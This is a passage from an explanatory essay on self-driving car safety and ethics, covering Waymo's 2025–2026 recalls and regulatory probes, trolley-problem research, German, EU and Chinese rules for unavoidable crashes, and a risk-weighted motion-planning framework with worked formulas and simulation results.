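On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's fix is adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In its opening statement, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that every affected car had the fix.

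That is a poor result for a remedy, but it doesn't prove that the change of priority failed. Some cars may have passed buses for reasons the recall never addressed, as the car on East Oltorf Street did after the agent's answer. The number of incidents would also rise if the cars met more buses or people reported violations more often. NHTSA intends to identify the causes of the later incidents and judge the remedy.

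Waymo responds that it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This suggests some improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Some violations also go uncited, including the first case that Waymo linked to the fault, in September 2025.

### Driving into closed lanes

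Waymo described similar trouble with freeway closures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Arizona, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. The closures were planned, so the cars could in principle have received this information without reading a sign. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

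On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said the software had put avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, saying the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Slade's account fits the first explanation, though one passenger's impression can't settle the matter. If the software treated the merging traffic as the greater danger, it may have scored a gap between two cones as the safest way out.

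Waymo first filed this recall with NHTSA on 17 June, covering 3,871 vehicles and describing the remedy only in general terms. Its amended report gives the details. The update improved the recognition of construction zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, a useful precaution because the software doesn't have to be sure. Waymo also improved its identification of planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

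The update therefore dealt with both suspected causes, but cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all three involving an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

Flooding can also close a lane, and Waymo's cars had trouble with that too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, describes a fault on faster roads in which a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down and keep going. The software's response was too weak even though it had detected the danger.

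### A police roadblock and an officer's hand signals

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, the zigzagging police manoeuvre that had once puzzled Hogan. Police usually use it to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris or a crash ahead. The car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

In a rolling roadblock, police close the road by how they drive. There are no cones, signs or painted lines, and the lanes beyond look open. If the software classed the patrol car only as a slow vehicle, overtaking would have been an ordinary response. Hogan warns that a robotaxi that gets past could be driving on a road that construction workers and police believe is closed.

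California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. The attempt to pass the roadblock also contributed to the order. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The following week, Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide.

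On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

The other recall followed a collision and concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car seems to have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would assume that an officer hidden by a passing lorry was still there and still meant "stop". Cruise's software made a similar error in San Francisco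 when it lost track of the woman underneath the car. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Remembering the officer solves only part of the problem. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's diversion leads onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive. A camera can recognise the gesture, but the software must also determine who has the authority to override a traffic signal and which of the car's own restrictions that authority can set aside.

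### Sorting the failures by cause

The incidents look alike to a bystander because most involve a car going where it should have stayed out. But they had different causes within the system and need different fixes.

| Cause | Clearest example | What a repair has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Misread fact | Cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Recognition of signs, or advance information about closures |
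| Wrong prediction | The software calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way | How the software infers what others intend |
| Wrong priority | Clearing the way outranked staying stopped for the bus | The order of the norms |
| Wrong human answer | A remote agent said that the bus had no active signals | The agent's view and training, or how much one answer can permit |
| Missing concept | A car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock | The situations that the software can represent |

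The first school bus fault had two of these causes, poor prediction and poor ranking. Improving either would have prevented it, so a weakness in one could go unnoticed while the other worked well. The roadblock is harder to classify with certainty, because the car may have recognised the police vehicle but ranked its own progress too highly. The hand-signal collision does not fit clearly into either of two rows in the table. The car read the signal correctly, but it apparently had no adequate way to represent an instruction that remains valid when nobody is visibly giving it.

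An accurate diagnosis matters because fixing one cause can leave the others in place. Giving construction zones higher priority won't help a car that hasn't noticed the cones, and a car that recognizes cones better may still miss a roadblock without them. In its information request, NHTSA asked for video of each school bus incident and a reconstruction of the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. If those didn't explain the car's decision, NHTSA wanted more detail on perception and planning. Investigators can use such records to tell whether the car made a wrong prediction or set the wrong priorities.

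### Does it matter if nobody was hurt?

Waymo reported no collisions from the original school bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. It also told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users worked fully while its cars were passing buses. By this account, the cars could still detect and avoid people when they failed to stop for a bus. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

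The absence of injuries is evidence that the cars were still avoiding people they could detect. But the school bus rule exists largely to protect children whom a driver can't see in time, such as a child who runs out from behind the bus. Software has trouble detecting them too, so collision avoidance is weakest in the situations where the rule matters most. A low overall crash rate doesn't show how the cars perform in those situations.

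People also rely on these rules when they decide what is safe to do. A child learns to cross when the stop arm is out, and someone repairing a closed lane may work with their back to the traffic. Both have stopped watching because they expect cars to stay away. A car that enters the space exposes them to a risk they had no chance to refuse, even if it would brake in time. The California regulator issued its order out of much the same concern for the people working in the closures, without waiting for one of them to be hit.

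Waymo's comparison with human drivers is more useful for judging whether its cars are unusually bad around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people pass buses illegally, and the morning on East Oltorf Street suggests that human drivers can be very bad at stopping for them. Four drivers went past the bus while the Waymo car was stationary, so the street would have been unsafe for the students even without driverless cars.

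A police officer can fine those drivers only one at a time, while Waymo updated all its affected cars in less than two weeks. Being able to update every car is a strong argument for driverless fleets, as long as the update fixes the problem. Waymo had spread the faulty prediction method through its fleet the same way in September.

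## Should a car be programmed for crashes in which someone must be harmed?

A car behind a stopped school bus can avoid harming anyone by waiting. Philosophers and psychologists have focused more on imaginary crashes in which every option hurts somebody, asking whom the software should spare. Governments have since written rules for such crashes.

### From a tram to a car

In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track onto another. Five people are working on the first track and one on the second. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later named this the "trolley problem" and added variants. In one, a bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think that would be wrong, although it also kills one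 person to save five. Philosophers have argued ever since about why the two cases differ.

In the car version, a self-driving car can't stop in time, and its software takes the tram driver's place. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects several children playing ahead. It can either drive off the cliff, killing its occupant, or continue towards the children.

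Unlike the tram driver, who decides on the spot, an engineer decides long before any crash and for every copy of the car. The possible victims now include the person who bought the car or paid for the ride.

### The car that people want others to buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of about 1,900 American participants. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

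The researchers then asked people to imagine riding with a family member, and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that minimised deaths. People still considered the car that minimised deaths more moral. The researchers call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to ride in a protective car while others buy the ones that minimise deaths.

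A government could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that the law could therefore increase deaths overall if it kept people in more dangerous human-driven cars.

The reluctance may be weaker than the headline result suggests. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that respondents who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimised deaths, and that most car journeys have only one occupant. Robotaxi passengers also don't choose the car's software as a buyer might, though they can refuse to ride.

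### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put the question to a much larger public. Their website, which went online in 2016, presents scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. Visitors see two pictures, one of the car staying on course and one of it swerving, and choose who dies. Each session has 13 such choices.

The dilemmas varied in nine ways. Eight concerned the potential victims: whether they were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low social status, and crossing legally or illegally. The ninth was whether the car had to swerve to spare them. According to Inside Science, the site gathered nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in 18 months.

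The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to spare those crossing legally and those of higher status, but only slightly preferred staying on course to swerving.

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists largely of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents in countries with greater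 economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

The sample was enormous but not representative, because visitors chose to take part and were mostly young, male and university-educated. Its size reduces random error but doesn't correct this selection bias.

The format is a more serious problem, because visitors had to pick one side. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, also let people choose to have the car treat both sides equally, most wanted it to ignore gender, age and social status. The original answers therefore show which way people lean when forced to discriminate, which most would apparently rather not do.

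The finding about numbers looks more robust. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove in virtual reality and had to steer into one of two occupied lanes. They generally spared the larger group, and other features had limited influence.

### Must the makers choose whom to save?

Much of this research relies on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

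1. Some crashes will be unavoidable, and in a few of them the car will still be able to determine who gets hurt.
2. The car will know enough about the people and the likely outcomes to choose between them.
3. What it does will follow from its makers' earlier decisions, and leaving the case out is also a decision.
4. The makers must therefore decide whom to save.
5. Since philosophers disagree about the answer, the makers should take account of what the public prefers.

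Critics have attacked every step. Johannes Himmelreich (2018) argues in *Never Mind the Trolley* that the first step requires an odd combination of circumstances, in which the car has too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose the victim.

A rough calculation shows how narrow that window is. Suppose someone steps out in front of a car that responds instantly. Its tyres allow it to brake or move sideways at 8 m/s², and it must shift 2 metres to miss the person. At *v* metres per second, it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop and about 0.71*v* metres to swerve.

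| Speed | Needed to stop | Needed to swerve | Range in which it can only swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m | None |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m | About 2 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m | About 29 m |

The car can stop if the person appears beyond this range, and it will hit them whatever it does if they appear closer. At 50 km/h the car crosses the range in a sixth of a second. Even within the range, there is no dilemma unless someone else is standing where the car would swerve. At 100 km/h the range is much longer, but roads with that speed limit have few pedestrians.

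In the fatal Tempe crash, Uber's car could have braked earlier for Elaine Herzberg, and in the San Francisco dragging, Cruise's car could have stayed where it was. Neither action would have endangered anyone else, so neither case was a dilemma in which someone had to be harmed. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) argues that such dilemmas are too rare, too hard to detect and too hard to act on to guide the design of a car.

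Defenders of trolley cases have two good replies. The first is that even very rare events will occur if a fleet drives enough miles, and somebody may die in each one. The second comes from Geoff Keeling, who argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the cases needn't be realistic to be useful. A simplified case can isolate one feature, such as the number of people, and help us judge whether it matters morally. Keeling's argument supports using trolley cases to think about ethics, but it doesn't show that a car needs a routine for selecting victims.

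### What would the car know?

The Moral Machine showed its visitors who was a doctor, who was a criminal, and exactly who would die. A car has only its detections and predictions, and either may be wrong. The commission acknowledged in 2017 that no car had the information to compare possible injuries reliably. Cars still largely lack that information about outcomes, because a pedestrian may jump back, a passenger may survive hitting a wall, and the car may skid.

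Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids think that makers have to decide how cars should behave in accidents, but they argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the trolley problem is a poor model for the decision. One of their main objections is that someone facing the trolley problem compares certain deaths, whereas a car's programmers compare chances of harm, which raises different moral questions. They also point out that the trolley problem sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which a manufacturer can't do.

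The objection that a car can't detect people's personal features is weakening. Systems such as VLM-VPI already sort pedestrians by age group, so a car may soon be able to apply a preference for the young. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't will soon need a moral reason.

### Is saying nothing also a choice?

The third step is the hardest to avoid. An engineer could program the car to brake as hard as possible and stay in its lane, without any instructions about victims. That rule treats everyone the same, but it still determines who gets hit, which is whoever is in front. Similarly, in nuTonomy's simulation, reordering two general rules about collisions changed which vehicle the car hit.

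Two Chinese papers disagree about how much follows from this. In *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms*, Li Dashan accepts "first-order" algorithms, which cover traffic law, safety, efficiency and comfort. Li rejects "higher-order" algorithms, which would apply a moral theory such as utilitarianism, as unnecessary and infeasible. Li argues that the software's purpose is to make the car an expert driver, and that adding a moral theory would interfere with that.

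Luo and Mei reply in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?* that the distinction is pointless, because following the law and improving safety aren't moral algorithms. They think real moral algorithms would reduce losses, make it clearer who is responsible and increase public trust. They want the government to impose a single standard after wide discussion. They also argue that responsibility for a crash moves back to the design stage as cars become more capable, with or without a moral algorithm.

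Luo and Mei are right that makers can't avoid responsibility by leaving the subject out. But the argument's conclusion, that makers must "decide whom to save", is ambiguous. It could mean that they must adopt a general policy for emergencies, which is clearly true, or that they must rank kinds of people, which doesn't follow from the first three steps. For example, "brake hard, and don't steer towards anyone" is a complete policy that doesn't mention age or status.

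Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan offer a better version of the worry in another paper (2019), on the "bull bar", a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the occupants but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. People who fit bull bars don't choose a particular victim, but over thousands of crashes the bars change who dies. Driving software can shift danger in the same way through its ordinary settings for speed and for the distance it keeps from others.

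### Does the public know best?

*What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from polls and experimental philosophy, which may not reflect how people actually behave. Even perfect survey data would only show what people prefer. Most respondents favoured characters of higher status, but hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to let a homeless person die. National differences add a practical difficulty, since a car that followed local preferences would have to change its ethical settings when it crossed a border.

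Awad and colleagues argue that regulators should know about the results, but they don't ask governments to follow them. People may refuse to use cars whose behaviour they find offensive, they argue, and a government that overrules a strong preference should be ready to explain why. This is a reasonable use of the data, because public opinion is a poor basis for making decisions but can help regulators predict which ones they will have to defend.

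### Germany: no personal features, no trading of victims

The German transport minister appointed the ethics commission in 2016. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, car industry executives and the president of the country's main motoring club. They published 20 rules in June 2017.

Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas by using better brakes and sensors, restricting where the cars may drive, and making them drive defensively. If harm is unavoidable, Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The commission admitted that this could backfire, for instance if the property were a road tanker full of oil. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and, in most cases, it offered the greatest reduction in accidents.

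Under the commission's Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A German driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not to blame in the circumstances. The commission did not think that such a judgement, made afterwards about one driver, could be turned into a general instruction written beforehand.

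Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, which contradicts the Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing the young. It also bans "offsetting" victims against one another, and forbids the people who create the risks of driving from sacrificing those who aren't involved. But under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

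The rule against trading one life for five seems to conflict with programming the car to injure as few people as possible. The commission answers that a known person on a known track has a right not to be sacrificed, but when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, and a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest. It compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

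Suppose a car must hit either one person on the left or five on the right, and each of the six people is equally likely to be the one on the left. If the car always hits the smaller group, each person has a one in six chance of dying. If it always hits the larger group, the chance is five in six. All six would choose the first rule before they knew their places.

The reasoning fails if people are not equally likely to be among those saved, and on real roads they are not. A cyclist who usually rides alone would more often be the one harmed, and people who walk in groups would more often be among the five saved. The rule would therefore protect some people at the expense of others, violating the commission's own condition that the risk fall "in equal measure". The commission's members also failed to agree about cases in which everyone is already in immediate danger and the only question is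 how many to save, and they recommended further study.

The rules don't fully settle the hillside case either. The commission refused to require car users to die for others, so the occupant needn't go over the cliff. But if the children count as uninvolved, the car mustn't sacrifice them. The commission used the example mainly to argue that a programmer who decides such a question takes away the driver's freedom to decide it. That concern applies less to a robotaxi, which has no driver.

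Germany's parliament wrote part of this into law in July 2021. The federal government's bill for that law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. The system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The clause doesn't repeat the ban on offsetting victims, so it leaves open whether the software may consider the number of victims.

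### Europe: judge the driving before the crash

The European Commission's expert group, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, who had led the social dilemma study, took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group treats a dilemma as an extreme case of the risk management a car does all the time, and doubts that anyone could pinpoint when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. It also thinks it may be impermissible to let a car actively choose to hit a particular person.

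So the group does not specify an outcome. It considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car managed risk properly throughout the lead-up, including the risk to vulnerable road users, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This suits the way planners work, because engineers don't need a separate crash module. But the second condition could be very strict. With hindsight, an investigator can nearly always say that a slower car would have had time to stop, and the group doesn't say how much slower it would have been reasonable to drive.

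In 2022, the European Union set binding conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. The software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritise the protection of people inside the car over that of people outside. The second rule forbids the protective car that respondents in the social dilemma study preferred for themselves. Those respondents had also disliked the idea of regulating the dilemma. The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to provide for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

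### China: minimise harm

China's Ministry of Science and Technology released ethical guidelines for driving automation on 23 July 2025. Li Menghan of China Daily (2025, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*) reports that the systems must prioritise human life inside and outside the vehicle. In an unavoidable accident, they should show great respect for life and actively look for ways to minimise harm. Gong Ke, a member of the national subcommittee on AI ethics, told Wang (2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*) that harm to humans should be reduced "to the greatest extent". Gong also listed algorithmic discrimination among the risks the guidelines address.

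An engineer told to "minimise harm" would still have to decide how to compare one death with three broken legs, though the instruction sounds more precise than the German rules. The German commission's objection to offsetting victims would also apply if the car reduced total harm by steering into someone who had been safe.

The table compares the answers to three standard dilemmas.

| Source | Child or older person? | One person or five? | Passenger or person outside? |
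|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Ignore age | No trading of victims, though general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Passengers have no duty to die, but uninvolved people must not be sacrificed |
| European expert group, 2020 | No fixed answer; judge how the car managed risk beforehand | Same | Same |
| German bill, 2021 | Ignore age | No specific answer | No specific answer |
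| EU approval rules, 2022 | Ignore age | No specific answer | People outside must not rank below passengers |
| Chinese guidelines, 2025 | Guard against discrimination | Minimise harm | Protect both |

There is more agreement on rejecting discrimination than on whether the number of people harmed should matter, which has the least agreement even though sparing the larger group was among the public's strongest preferences. An engineer could obey all five by programming the car to brake early, reduce the force of any impact it can't avoid, and never steer towards a person who would otherwise be safe. That policy would sometimes let five people die where a swerve would have killed one. This seems better than allowing software to kill a bystander based on a prediction, at least while predictions are so unreliable.

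The German commission and the European group both put most weight on what happens before a dilemma arises. In the rough calculation above, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removed the range in which the car could swerve but not stop. Slowing down outside a school will therefore reduce the number of dilemmas a car faces, though it adds a few seconds to its passengers' journey.

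## How should risk be shared among road users?

A car affects other people's safety through its position in the lane as well as its speed. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives the example of a self-driving car with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping right puts the cyclist in more danger, while keeping left puts the car's own passengers in more danger because the lorry is so much heavier than the car. Any position the car takes divides the danger between the cyclist and its passengers.

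The ethics of risk is the study of when it is acceptable to expose people to a chance of harm, and how that risk should be shared. It applies to every moment of a drive, not just to rare crash dilemmas. Commercial incentives are a worry because respondents in the social dilemma study preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. A manufacturer could please such customers by having its cars keep slightly closer to cyclists than to lorries, and no single drive would reveal the pattern.

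Engineers usually define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of an injury rated 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a risk of 0.004. bidt's *Ethical decisions of autonomous vehicles* explains that a car that moves closer to a cyclist raises both the chance of a collision and the harm the cyclist can expect.

### Estimating probability and harm

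*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) gives the fullest description of a planner of this kind. Ten times a second, the planner generates many candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. It estimates the risk each one poses to each road user, sets aside those that are too dangerous and scores the rest.

The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. For each tenth of a second ahead, the network gives a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the road user's most likely position. The planner adds up the probability that falls within the space its own car would occupy at that moment. If 1% of a cyclist's distribution falls there, the collision probability is about 1%.

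Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a person's speed:

Δ*v* = *M* / (*m* + *M*) × √(*v*² + *u*² − 2*vu* cos *α*)

Here *m* and *v* are the mass and speed of the person's own vehicle (or of the person, if on foot), *M* and *u* are those of the other party, and *α* is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 4 m/s, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The square root comes to 10 m/s, so the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s.

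A second formula turns Δ*v* into a harm score:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, so that *H* is the probability of a serious or worse injury. The value of *c*₂ depends on which part of a vehicle is hit, and the model uses a separate set of constants for people who are not enclosed in a vehicle. It ignores property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

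For each person, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by its harm at each moment, and takes the highest value as that person's risk for the whole trajectory. It doesn't add the values together, because a possible collision with a cyclist at 1.0 seconds and one at 1.1 seconds are mostly the same crash, which a sum would count twice.

### Five principles and their formulas

The planner then applies five principles. Four of them go into a cost function, where *R*ᵢ and *H*ᵢ are the risk and harm to person *i*, and *n* is the number of people.

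- Lowest total risk: *B* = (sum of all *R*ᵢ) / *n*. This is the utilitarian part, in which a large saving for one person can outweigh a small loss for another.
- Equal treatment: *E* = (sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs). It is zero when everyone bears the same risk.
- Priority for the worst-off: *W* = (largest *H*ᵢ)^*γ*. This looks only at the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent *γ* shrinks it to a size comparable with the other terms. If *γ* is 10, for example, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.001.
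- Responsibility: *D* = sum of *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far person *i* is responsible for the danger.

The thesis combines them as

*J* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*W* − *w*₁*D* / *n*

and the planner adds costs for slow progress and discomfort. The last term is a discount. If a cyclist has an *r* of 0.5, her risk counts for half as much in the total. The division by *n* is essential, and the version published in 2022 lacked it. Without it, the discount could exceed the cost it was meant to reduce, and the planner would have gained by putting a responsible person in more danger.

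The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, is a threshold. If any trajectories have risks below it, the planner must choose from those. If none do, the planner ignores progress and comfort and minimises *J* alone.

Geisslinger shows why no single principle is enough. Suppose one option is certain to do two people the greatest possible harm, and the other gives one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury. A car following only the equality principle would take the first option, because that option exposes both people to the same risk.

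### Two ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car can take either of two trajectories past a cyclist, with a lorry coming the other way. The lorry driver is in little danger, so the example leaves them out. The first trajectory gives the car's passengers a risk of 0.001 and the cyclist a risk of 0.004. The second leaves the cyclist more room and gives both the passengers and the cyclist a risk of 0.003. The first has the lower total risk (0.005 against 0.006), but the second has the lower maximum risk (0.003 against 0.004).

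The principle of priority for the worst-off doesn't favour the second trajectory, because its formula uses harm without probability. Say the lorry would do the passengers a harm of 0.5 and the car would do the cyclist a harm of 0.4. If the car drives at the same speed on both trajectories, those figures hardly change, so the worst possible harm is 0.5 either way and the principle favours neither trajectory. It mostly favours driving slowly. To protect whoever bears the greatest risk, the formula would need *R* in place of *H*.

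The choice therefore depends on how the designers weigh total risk against equality. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, as a placeholder until society could agree on better weights. The thesis then describes an online survey of the public, in which participants chose between two ways of dividing risk between two imaginary people. The survey follows the American philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness best when they don't know which position they will occupy.

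In one sample question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a 0.6 harm and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a 0.4 harm and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm (1.0). The total risk, probability multiplied by harm, is 0.48 in both, so the choice is between spreading the risk more evenly (B) and avoiding the worst injury (A).

Geisslinger used the answers of 247 people to calculate average weights of about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst injury and 0.12 for equality. The table applies both sets of weights to the two trajectories and to a third trajectory that gives the passengers and the cyclist a risk of 0.004 each. Risks and costs are in thousandths, and the costs leave out the worst-injury term, which is the same for all three trajectories.

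| Trajectory | Passengers | Cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost, equal weights | Cost, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.69 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.59 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.12 |

The second trajectory ranks first under both sets of weights, though only narrowly with the survey's. With the equal weights, the third trajectory also ranks above the first, which is hard to defend because it quadruples the passengers' risk without reducing the cyclist's. Philosophers call this "levelling down". With these formulas, it can happen whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. It doesn't happen with the survey weights, but only because the respondents cared little about equality.

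Accounting for the cyclist's responsibility can reverse the result. If she has just ridden through a red light and the software sets *r* at 0.5, the survey-weighted costs become 1.16 for the first trajectory and 1.19 for the second, so the car takes the first and passes closer to her.

### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios?

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and invented traffic scenes. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised risk only to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not factor in risk. With equal weights, their planner produced much lower maximum risks to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, and similar maximum risks to the car itself.

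Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights and published the harm scores from the simulated crashes, summed over all scenarios. The column below for other vehicles shows the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own car | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
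| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst injury only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The biggest gain came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused only slightly more than half as much harm as the standard one, and less than half as much to vulnerable road users, presumably because a car that avoids crashes to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit.

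Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and increased harm to its own car by 6%. The thesis describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car. But harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the self-driving car, so most of the extra harm fell on people who had not chosen to ride in one.

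The fairness principles added very little. A planner that minimised only total risk caused slightly less harm overall than the combined planner and protected vulnerable road users almost as well. This is partly because the harm model already gives pedestrians and cyclists higher scores, so minimising the total steers the car away from them. A planner that minimised only the worst injury did nearly as badly as one that ignored risk.

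These differences are small, so they warrant caution, since one severe crash can add almost 1 to a total. The scenarios are also harder than normal traffic because their designers deliberately made many of them dangerous. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 cut the combined planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. In one scene on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic, the car overtook a slow scooter when it had no threshold and stayed behind when the limit was 1 in 10 million. But tightening the limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million raised total harm to 12.73. The simulated traffic follows fixed paths, so a car that slows down or stops to be safe may be hit from behind by a vehicle that can't react.

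*Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues, 2023) made a first attempt to derive a threshold for acceptable risk by comparing self-driving cars with other forms of transport and allowing for what people will accept from a machine. This is a sensible place to start, but a risk per journey or per kilometre doesn't translate directly into a limit for a plan that covers two seconds of driving.

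### Duties and claims

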